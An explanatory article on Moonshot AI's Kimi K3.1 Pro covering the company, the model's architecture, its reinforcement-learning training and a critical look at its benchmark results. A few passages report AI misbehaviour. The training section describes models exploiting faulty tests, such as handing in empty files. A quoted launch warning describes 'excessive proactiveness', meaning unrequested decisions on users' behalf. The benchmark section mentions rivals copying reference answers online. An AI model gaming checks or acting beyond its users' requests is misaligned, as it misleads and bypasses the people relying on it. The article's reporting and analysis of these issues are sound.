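# Kimi K3.1 Pro: Moonshot AI's open-weight model of October 2026

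## Moonshot AI, the Kimi models and the release in brief

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write text and computer code on request. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced it on 23 October 2026. On 4 November the company published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can now download them and run the model. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which it had released in July.

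### The company

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, whom he knew from Tsinghua University. Yang holds a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and had worked at Meta and Google. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album. Kimi is Yang's English nickname, which the company gave first to a chatbot, in October 2023, and then to the models behind it.

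Most of the large Chinese technology firms have invested in Moonshot AI. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, names Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the venture capital firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, as investors. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) adds IDG Capital, as well as China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, which both joined a round of more than $2 billion in May 2026.

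Moonshot was valued at $18 billion in April, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026), and by September investors were valuing it at $50 billion. ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), citing unnamed insiders, reports that annual recurring revenue, roughly a month's subscription income scaled up to a year, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. The September valuation is more than 160 times the June figure, so investors are paying almost entirely for future growth. Moonshot has filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong and is aiming for early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

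Moonshot is valued a little below two other Chinese model makers. China Money Network valued DeepSeek at about $74 billion and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January, at $66 billion. The ranking by model quality changes every few months. Kimi K3 put Moonshot in front in July, but newer models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had gained ground on the leaderboards by October, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

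American export controls bar all these companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that the shortage had pushed the company towards basic research and efficiency, since it could not simply add computing power.

### Basic concepts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. A common word such as "moon" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "moonshot" may split into "moon" and "shot". Kimi K3's list has about 160,000 entries, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and companies that sell access charge by the token.

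Parameters, commonly called weights, are the numbers inside the model that turn the tokens so far into a prediction of the next one. Suppose a formula estimates a flat's rent as *a* times the floor area plus *b*. Then *a* and *b* are its parameters, and fitting the formula to known rents sets their values. Training a language model sets its parameters in the same general way, and K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them. Press reports of the size vary. Gordon reported 2.7 trillion for K3, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported 3 trillion for the new model. The second figure comes from Moonshot calling both models "3T-class", which rounds up.

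A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens. This includes the request, any attached documents and whatever the model has already written. Kimi K3's limit is 1,048,576 tokens, enough for eight 100,000-word novels if each comes to about 130,000 tokens.

A mixture of experts divides much of the network into many small sub-networks, the "experts", and a routing step picks a few of them for each token, whereas the simplest kind of network uses every parameter for every token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so the token "moon" might go to one set of 16 and the next token to a quite different set. Two further experts, and the parts of the network outside the experts, process every token. About 104 billion parameters are active for each token, a little under 4% of the total. Processing a token therefore takes far less computation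 than the model's full size would suggest, but all 2.8 trillion parameters still have to be stored and available because the router may select any expert.

Training has two stages. In the first and longer one, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge general collection of text. If asked for the capital of Peru after this stage alone, the model may well continue with more quiz questions, because such text often does. Post-training, which covers everything afterwards, teaches it to answer "Lima".

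Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. For example, the model tries many times to fix a bug in a program, software tests each repair, and training makes the steps that led to passing repairs more likely. The method works best where a machine can check the result, which is one reason coding has advanced so fast. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over K3 to much more of this training, across "hundreds of downstream domains".

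An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For example, if asked to fix a website's broken login page, it might open the relevant files, run the site, read the error message, change a line and run the site again. The model itself only produces tokens, so software called a harness carries out its commands and returns the results to it. The harnesses mentioned most often are Kimi Code (from Moonshot), Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI).

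The harness can change how well a model performs. On one of Moonshot's in-house coding tests, K3 scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code, a small difference in favour of the competitor's software. A poorly matched harness can make a much bigger difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* launch post warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it.

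A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare models. Terminal-Bench, for example, gives an agent tasks to complete at a computer's command line, then runs tests on the results. Scores depend partly on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before answering. K3.1 Pro has three levels (low, medium and max), and companies usually publish results for the highest.

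The last distinction is between open-weight and closed models. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building can download an open-weight model, run it on its own machines and train it further on its own data. With a closed model, it has to send each request to the maker or to a cloud company acting for the maker, and the maker can alter or withdraw the model. The licence on an open-weight model may still restrict what people do with it. Moonshot's does, although news reports often call the Kimi models "open source".

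### From K2 to K3.1 Pro

The current line began in July 2025 with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, as Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. K2.5 followed in January 2026. It accepted images and video as input and could direct up to 100 copies of itself on parts of one job. K2.6 came in April. By the summer, American companies were using these models. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, drew on Kimi for its own model, Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash gave K2.6 some of its lower-level work.

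Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was far larger than any earlier open-weight model. The largest earlier ones from China, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. In its launch post, Moonshot ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models on general sale, and conceded "a noticeable gap in user experience". It released the weights and a technical report on 27 July, the last day of the period it had promised, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

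K3.1 Pro followed the same two steps. On 23 October Moonshot opened the model to users of its apps and to developers through its programming interface (API), and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It released a faster version, K3.1 Pro Highspeed, at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison tried the model through the API that day and noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it was "not yet open weights".

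For twelve days, K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model. Outside testers could reach it only through Moonshot's own service, which matters when reading the early test results. On 4 November, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next morning. Because of the time difference, Chinese accounts date the launch and the weights release a day later, to 24 October and 5 November.

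### The rival models

Six other models recur in comparisons with K3.1 Pro. The first four are closed and American, the other two Chinese.

- Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic, in San Francisco, and scored above K3.1 Pro on the main independent index in October.
- Claude Fable 5.1, also Anthropic's, is the successor to the Fable 5 that Moonshot had named as one of K3's superiors in July.
- GPT-6 Astra is a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
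- Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google's Gemini family.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an open-weight model from DeepSeek, in Hangzhou; some tables give its full name, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017.
- GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had surprised Western analysts earlier in the year by scoring close to the best American models.

### Main facts of the release

- Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November.
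- The model has 2.8 trillion total and about 104 billion active parameters, with a context window of about one million tokens. It accepts text and images.
- It is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, and Moonshot advertises it above all for coding, 3D modelling and financial research.
- Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index, the highest score of any open-weight model at the time.
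- Access through Moonshot's API cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output at launch.
- Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.
- The weights carry a licence of Moonshot's own, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists under the model's name.

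## How Kimi K3.1 Pro was built from Kimi K3

K3.1 Pro has as many parameters as Kimi K3 and almost the same structure. Moonshot did not repeat the long first stage of training, according to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅. Moonshot added reinforcement learning and changed how attention works in 24 of the model's 93 layers. The launch post does not mention the attention change.

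### From token to experts

K3 represents each token as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, and passes it through 93 layers in order. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. In the first layer, the feed-forward step is an ordinary network that uses all its parameters. In the other 92, it uses experts, according to *Kimi K3: Architecture and SGLang Day-0 Support* (2026), a guide from the makers of SGLang, a program for running large models.

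*GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to speed up the expert step on graphics chips, sets out the sizes involved. For one token in one layer, the step goes like this:

1. The router multiplies the vector by a table of learned numbers and gets 896 results, one for each expert. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns each result into a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router adds a correction to each score, with a different correction for each expert, and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals.
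3. It then drops the corrections and scales the 16 original scores so that they add up to 1. If it had picked only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.
4. A projection that all the experts share shrinks the vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and each of the 16 experts processes the shorter vector.
5. The model adds up the 16 results according to their weights and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. Finally it adds the output of the two shared experts, which process the full-length vector of every token.

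Moonshot calls this design Stable LatentMoE, where "latent" is the usual word for a compressed internal vector. The compression lets Moonshot fit about twice as many experts into a model of the same size, because an expert that worked on the full 7,168 numbers would need twice as many parameters. It also halves the data sent between chips, since the experts are spread across many of them.

Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its routed experts. Each routed expert holds three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to 2.72 trillion. Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026), an explainer on K3's first stage of training, gives the model's exact total as 2.78 trillion.

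| Part of the model | Stored (billions of parameters) | Used for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 | 49 |
| Shared experts | 12 | 12 |
| Everything else, mainly attention | about 45 | about 43 |
| Total | 2,780 | 104 |

The model uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, compared with 1.8% of those in the routed experts (16 of 896 experts). The routed experts hold 98% of the parameters but account for less than half of the computation.

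Designs like this are hard to train because a router tends to send more tokens to experts that are already good, so those improve further while others hardly learn anything. With a perfectly even load, each of K3's experts would process one token in 56. The usual remedy is to adjust the corrections in step 2 up or down by a small fixed amount during training, but developers have to choose that amount carefully. K3 instead uses Quantile Balancing, which calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores. According to Moonshot AI, this removes both the gradual adjustments and the need to choose their size.

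Moonshot also put a ceiling on the numbers inside each expert. An expert computes two values for each of its 3,072 internal units, a gate *g* and a signal *u*, and combines them with a formula called SiTU:

SiTU(*g*, *u*) = 4 tanh(*g*/4) × σ(*g*) × 25 tanh(*u*/25)

The tanh function roughly equals its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. With *g* and *u* both at 1, SiTU gives 0.72, close to the 0.73 from the usual unbounded formula, *g* × σ(*g*) × *u*. With *g* at 40 and *u* at 100, the usual formula gives 4,000, while SiTU stays just under 100. Very large values can make a big model's training fail, and that risk matters more when a failed run is this expensive.

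### Kimi Delta Attention

The expert step costs the same for every token, however long the text. Attention is what makes long texts expensive.

In full attention, the standard kind, the model computes three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far, and turns the results into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens so far

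Here *q* · *kᵢ* is large when the two vectors match well, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The output is the average of the tokens' values, using these weights. Three tokens with match scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The millionth token therefore needs a million comparisons in every full-attention layer. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the KV cache. Doubling the length of a text doubles the cache and roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

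Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), used in 69 of K3's 93 layers, replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. Each layer has many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism that can track different things. Each KDA head keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. That is 16,384 numbers, as many as in the uncompressed keys and values of 64 tokens. An ordinary uncompressed cache for the full context of about a million tokens would be about 16,000 times larger.

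For each new token, the model updates the table *S* as follows:

1. It fades the old contents: *S′* = Diag(*α*) *S*. Each of the 128 rows has its own fading factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the token.
2. It looks up what the table currently holds under the new token's key: *v*(old) = *S′*ᵀ*k*.
3. It corrects the entry towards the new value: *S* = *S′* + *β* *k* (*v* − *v*(old))ᵀ. The number *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to apply.
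4. It reads out an answer to the token's query: output = *S*ᵀ*q*.

The third step gives KDA the "delta" in its name, after the usual symbol for a difference. Suppose the table holds the value 3 under some key, a new token brings the value 5 under the same key, and nothing has faded. With *β* at 1, the entry becomes 3 + (5 − 3) = 5. The simplest forms of linear attention, the family KDA belongs to, only add new values to old ones, so the entry would become 8. Replacing the old value matters when, for example, an email thread moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday.

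KDA is the latest in a series of refinements to linear attention. *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) derives each from the one before. DeltaNet added the correction step. Gated DeltaNet added fading, with one factor for a head's whole table. KDA gives each row its own factor, so a head can drop some information quickly and keep the rest. Moonshot's Kimi Team first described KDA in *Kimi Linear* (2025).

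### The full-attention layers

A table of 16,384 numbers cannot store a million tokens exactly. If a user gives the model 2,000 pages of contracts and asks for the account number on page 3, KDA may have blurred or overwritten that number. K3 therefore keeps full attention in the other 24 layers, where the model can look up any earlier token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists these as layers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, plus layer 93.

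These layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of attention that DeepSeek invented. MLA stores one compressed vector per token, from which the model can rebuild the separate keys and values that ordinary attention stores for every head. K3's version is also "gated", meaning that the model multiplies the output of attention by learned factors, which can reduce the parts that aren't useful.

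The 24 full-attention layers contain no explicit information about word order. Most models add a signal of each token's position, because full attention alone treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection. K3 instead gets word order from its KDA layers, which update their tables one token at a time. A few earlier models also had no position signals in any layer, but K3 is the first such frontier model that Raschka knows of (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 2026).

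Only 24 of the 93 layers now need a cache that grows with the text, so the cache is about 74% smaller than if every layer used the same kind of full attention. The number of comparisons between tokens falls by the same share. Together with MLA's compression, these reductions make a context of a million tokens practical. But the 24 layers still compare each token with all the earlier ones, so their computation grows with the square of the text's length and makes up most of attention's computation in very long texts.

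It is harder to say how much quality the mixture gives up. The Kimi Team reported in *Kimi Linear* that a hybrid of KDA and full attention beat full attention alone in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, but these were Moonshot's own tests, on far smaller models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which compares how different models access their context, notes that K3 has the same pattern of layers as the earlier Kimi-Linear-48B, with 58 times as many parameters. It also found that full attention made up about a quarter of the layers in the median of seven models from 2026. A quarter may be a good compromise, or companies may be copying what has worked for others, and seven models are too few to tell.

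KDA also makes it harder for servers to reuse earlier computation. Reuse saves a great deal of work with agents, which send almost the same text again at every step, with a little added at the end. A server can cut off an ordinary cache at any token and reuse the results up to that point. But a KDA table is a running summary that can't be rewound, so the server has to save copies along the way. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had to redesign this part of their software for K3.

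### Attention Residuals

KDA and MLA carry information between tokens. Attention Residuals, the other main novelty in K3, carry it between layers.

In most language models each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads that total. By the last layer of a deep network the total has dozens of parts, all with the same weight, and the contribution of any one early layer may be hard to pick out. K3 uses a weighted sum:

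input = *α₀v₀* + *α₁v₁* + *α₂v₂* + …

Here *v₀* is the token's initial vector, and the other *v*s are the outputs of earlier parts of the network. The weights *α* add up to 1, and the model computes them with the same formula as in attention, except that each step in the network has a learned vector *w* in place of the query. A late layer can therefore give a large weight to the output of, say, the second part of the network and very little to the output of the fifth.

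Keeping every layer's output available would take a lot of memory, so K3 applies the weights to whole blocks of layers. It has eight blocks of up to 12 layers each, according to SGLang.

Moonshot AI estimates that all these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes this as improvement in the model for a given amount of computation. On that reading, quality that required 100 units of computing with K2's methods would require 40 with K3's. The estimate does not separate the contributions of KDA, Attention Residuals, the experts and the data.

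### The further training

K3 had already been through a good deal of reinforcement learning (RL) before its release in July. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, published on Hugging Face, outlines the sequence. Moonshot first trained the model on worked examples. It then used RL to produce nine specialist versions, one for each combination of subject area and reasoning effort. K3's technical report lists three areas (general, agentic and coding tasks), and K3 has three effort levels, which is consistent with nine specialists. Finally, Moonshot merged the specialists into a single model by distillation. That model wrote its own answers, and Moonshot used the specialists' predictions to correct them.

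The agent tasks needed 51 million sandboxes, according to codepointer. Sandboxes are virtual computers in which a model can run commands without harming anything outside. Some attempts ran to a million tokens, so Moonshot built a system that could save an unfinished attempt and the state of its sandbox.

In its launch post for K3, Moonshot AI warned that the model might show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request was unclear, because its training had stressed long and difficult tasks. Moonshot advised developers to write stricter limits into their instructions.

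For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot moved from training in three broad areas to what it calls joint RL across hundreds of domains. "Joint" implies the model trains on all of them together. Training on one domain after another is simpler, but a model can get worse at spreadsheets when it moves on to 3D modelling. It is unclear whether Moonshot still trained separate specialists along the way.

Moonshot AI says it reworked every layer of its training system for this purpose, and names several parts. An example of how RL often works makes three of them easier to understand. Suppose the model tries the same programming task eight times, and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the six failures less likely, in proportion to 0.25. If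 all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing and the computing time is wasted.

- **Rollout scheduling.** A rollout is one complete attempt. One attempt might finish in ten steps while another takes 500, and expensive chips stand idle if every attempt has to wait for the slowest. Scheduling decides which attempts run where and when.
- **Sandboxes.** Hundreds of domains need many kinds of virtual computer. A financial research task might need a browser and a spreadsheet program, and a 3D task a modelling program. Each has to start quickly and behave the same way each time.
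- **Environment checks.** An environment is a task together with its sandbox and its scoring rule. If the tests for a programming task accept an empty file, RL will teach the model to hand in empty files. If the task is impossible, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. Moonshot built one shared platform for finding such faults.

The last item may matter most. Engineers can check a few dozen environments by hand, but not hundreds of domains that presumably contain many tasks each, and a model under strong pressure to score well tends to exploit whatever errors remain. Moonshot says the work made each increase in computing power yield "stable, predictable returns" and brought gains in every domain. Testing the second claim would require results for all of the domains.

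### The switch to sparse attention

The launch post describes K3.1 Pro simply as K3 with more post-training. A change to the attention layers became known when Moonshot released the weights. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported on 5 November that the company had replaced some of the full-attention layers with gated sparse attention to process long contexts more efficiently.

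Raschka reports more specifically that K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 KDA layers and replaces all 24 gated MLA layers with a gated version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The developers of vLLM, whose software must match the model's structure exactly to run it, also describe K3.1 Pro as "sparse attention on a KDA hybrid". Moonshot AI's model page on Hugging Face supports this indirectly by listing the architecture under a new label, kimi_k31, which a model that differed from K3 only in its parameter values would not need. The change is therefore well established, and Raschka's count is the better guide to its extent because it accounts for all 93 layers.

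Sparse attention adds a quick first pass. For each new token, a small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough score:

score of token *s* = the sum over a few small heads of *wⱼ* × max(0, *qⱼ* · *kₛ*)

These queries and keys are much smaller than the ones in the main attention step, so the scores take little computation. The layer then applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. When DeepSeek introduced the method in 2025, its model selected 2,048 tokens. If K3.1 Pro used the same number, a token at the end of a million-token text would need 2,048 full comparisons in each of these layers instead of about a million.

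In K3, these 24 layers were the only ones whose work grew with the length of the text. The change reduces that growth but does not remove it. The indexer still scores every earlier token, and the cache still has to hold all of them because any one might be selected later. The main savings are in computation and in how much of the cache the chips have to read for each new token. The change also introduces a new kind of error, because the layer cannot use a token that matters if the indexer gives it a low score.

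Z.ai had already combined ideas from Moonshot and DeepSeek in GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses Kimi's attention in 34 of its 45 layers alongside a DeepSeek design, as 李 reported in September (*Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, 2026). Chinese companies publish their architectures and weights, so one can adopt another's good idea within months.

The switch also complicates the description of K3.1 Pro as a post-trained K3. An indexer has to learn which tokens matter. When DeepSeek converted one of its models, it first trained the indexer to imitate full attention, then trained the whole model to adapt to attending to fewer tokens. Moonshot must have done something similar, either before or during the reinforcement learning. If this took a large amount of general text, it would fall somewhere between what people usually call pretraining and post-training.

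### What Moonshot has not disclosed

Moonshot is open about how it builds its models but discloses much less about the resources it uses. As Tencent Technology pointed out, it did not disclose the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the hours of chip time for K3's first stage of training. Without these figures, the total amount of computing can't be calculated. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K3 would need about 6 × 10²³ operations for each trillion tokens.

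Even less is known about K3.1 Pro. Moonshot calls the post-training compute "substantially larger" than K3's, which could mean twice as much or twenty times as much. It has not published the training tasks or explained how it trained the new attention layers. There appears to be no technical report on K3.1 Pro like the 47-page one on K3, which included details missing from K3's launch post, such as the number of active parameters.

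Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much each change contributed to K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3. At least four things changed at about the same time: the amount of RL, the range of tasks, the quality of the environments and the attention layers. Moonshot also removed security data from the training. To separate the effects, someone would have to train several versions of the model with one change each, which would be very expensive.

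The extra reinforcement learning is still the most likely main cause. Sparse attention is meant to save money, and at best it should match the full attention it replaced. But it may have helped indirectly. If Moonshot switched to it before the RL, long attempts became cheaper, so Moonshot could run more of them on the same budget.

Outside researchers with enough hardware could measure how much accuracy K3.1 Pro loses by using sparse attention. They could run the model on the same long documents twice, once normally and once with the indexer selecting every token, which turns sparse attention into full attention without changing the parameters. Measuring the effect of the RL would require Moonshot's tasks, sandboxes and scoring rules as well as its computing power.

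## Moonshot's own benchmark results

Moonshot's launch post compares K3.1 Pro with five rivals: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Moonshot says the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". That is true of most of the results, but K3.1 Pro is far behind on a few tests.

### Wins and losses

问舟 reproduced Moonshot's table when the weights came out, and Franzen gives the figures for OfficeQA Pro. Here are the scores, out of 100, for ten of the tests.

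| Test | What the model has to do | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Complete whole software projects that take hours | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Answer questions from real financial documents | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| DeepSWE | Fix new problems in real software projects | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out complex agent tasks | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
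| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete realistic command-line tasks with limited resources | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| BenchCAD with tools | Rebuild a 3D object as design code from pictures of it | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | Solve long engineering problems (Moonshot's own test) | 61.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| PostTrainBench | Improve a small language model by training it | 36.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 |
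| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific computing at the command line | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| Program Bench | Rebuild a program without seeing its code | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |

Moonshot also reports results for searching the web, reading charts and answering expert questions. K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on 13 of the 24 rows with scores for both models and trails on 11. It beats GPT-6 Astra on 15 rows, trails on seven and ties on one. These totals are only a rough guide, because some rows overlap (BenchCAD appears both with and without tools) and Moonshot chose which tests to include.

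K3.1 Pro is roughly level with Opus on many tasks and much weaker on a few. Among the tests scored out of 100, its biggest lead is 5.4 points, on SWE Marathon, and its biggest deficits are 33.5 points on Program Bench and 25.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

On Program Bench, the model gets a finished command-line program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. If the original sorts names, for example, the model has to find out how it treats blank lines, accents and duplicate entries, and reproduce that behavior. K3.1 Pro scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 29.1.

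Terminal-Bench-Science is at version 0.1, so its tasks may still change substantially. The closed models' scores on it also vary widely, and Fable 5.1 scored 40.0, only about two points above K3.1 Pro. Even so, Franzen advises scientific-computing teams to keep other models in their trials, which is sensible because K3.1 Pro trails two rivals by 25 to 30 points.

DeepSWE uses recent problems from real projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the top score, 77.0. DeepSWE is the only coding test in the table on which another open-weight model beats K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro leads DeepSeek's model by more than 23 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

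K3.1 Pro's result on OfficeQA Pro v2 supports Moonshot's advertising of the model for financial research. According to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model has to find the relevant material in real financial files, check whether figures in different documents contradict each other, and work out the answer step by step. A question might require last year's revenue from one report and a later correction from another. K3.1 Pro has the highest score Moonshot reports, but it leads Opus by only 2.2 points.

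### How Moonshot ran the tests

The footnotes to the launch post describe the test conditions. In a newsletter article on the release, *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier*, Andreas Maier (2026) concluded that the comparisons with closed models are "not like for like". However, Moonshot's choices don't all favor its own model.

Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro at maximum reasoning effort. The table also labels the rivals' scores "max", so K3.1 Pro has no obvious advantage, though one company's maximum may involve far more computation than another's. The scores show what the model can do when cost and waiting time matter little, so someone who uses the low setting should expect weaker results. 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0 all three effort levels lie on the "Pareto frontier" of score and cost per task, meaning that none of the other models compared scored higher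 for the same money.

The labels for the three American models include "w/ fallback", which probably means that a second model answered when the first one's safety filters blocked a request. If so, their scores are higher than if blocked requests had counted as zero, but perhaps lower than if the main model had answered them.

Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro in Anthropic's Claude Code for most tests. This could have lowered the model's scores, since Moonshot's own harness might suit it better. It could also have raised them, since K3 had done slightly better in Claude Code and Moonshot may have tried several harnesses and reported the best result.

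The choice of harness can matter much more. The *Kimi K3 Agent Harness Benchmark* (2026) ran K3 in eight harnesses, with the same tools and the same 25 business-software tasks, and found a gap of 20 percentage points, or five tasks, between the best and worst pass rates. Chance may account for some of that gap, but even half of it would be larger than any lead K3.1 Pro has over Opus in the table.

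Moonshot took the rivals' scores from public leaderboards, from other companies' posts and system cards (the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks), and from its own runs. Each source has a different bias:

- A company usually publishes the best result it can get for its own model, so figures from rivals' posts tend to make K3.1 Pro look worse by comparison.
- A leaderboard may run every model in the same simple harness, which can lower the score of a rival that works better in its own.
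- When Moonshot ran a rival itself, its engineers presumably knew that model less well than their own and had less reason to spend days improving the setup. This favours K3.1 Pro.

On OfficeQA Pro v2, Moonshot gave zero marks to rivals' runs in which the model looked up the reference answers online. Maier calls the rule reasonable but points out that Moonshot both applies it and benefits from it. A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can analyse the documents, but zero is harsh if it would have reached the right answer anyway. Blocking the website and running the question again would be fairer.

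The rule can only lower the rivals' scores, and K3.1 Pro's lead over Opus is small enough for this to matter. If Opus looked up the answers to 3% of the questions but could have solved those questions itself, its score without the penalty would be 65.2, above K3.1 Pro's 64.4. GPT-6 Astra would catch up only if that share were more than 10%. It is unclear whether Moonshot checked its own model's runs in the same way.

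The format of the documents may also have played a part. When Moonshot tested K3 on the earlier OfficeQA Pro in July, it turned every PDF into images and supplied no machine-readable text, according to the website Tabbit. If Moonshot did this again, the test favoured models that read images well, as K3.1 Pro does. It scored 90.0 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, just above Opus at 89.8.

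For Program Bench, Moonshot counted each rebuilt program as a success if it reached a set pass mark and as a failure otherwise. Reporting the average share of hidden tests passed instead could rank the models differently. Suppose model A rebuilds two programs, one that passes all its tests and one that passes half, while model B's two programs each pass 80%. Model B has the higher average, 80% to 75%, but with a pass mark of 95%, model A scores 50% and model B scores zero.

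Moonshot chose the pass mark and could have picked the one that best suited its own model. K3.1 Pro still scored less than half of what Opus did, so the choice can't have helped it much, although a different mark might have made it look even worse.

K3.1 Pro's score of 31.5 can't be compared with the 77.8 that NVIDIA's page on K3 gives that model on the same benchmark, so the two scores don't show which model is better at rebuilding programs. K3's score is the average share of hidden tests passed, according to Tabbit's guide to K3's coding results, while K3.1 Pro's depends on the pass mark.

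Hardware may have affected K3.1 Pro's score on PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve a small language model. Tabbit reports that in July Moonshot ran this test for K3 on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China. An agent with a slower chip can try fewer ideas in ten hours. If Moonshot used the H20 again and took the rivals' scores from runs on the H100, the chip accounts for part of K3.1 Pro's five-to-eight-point deficit against the closed models.

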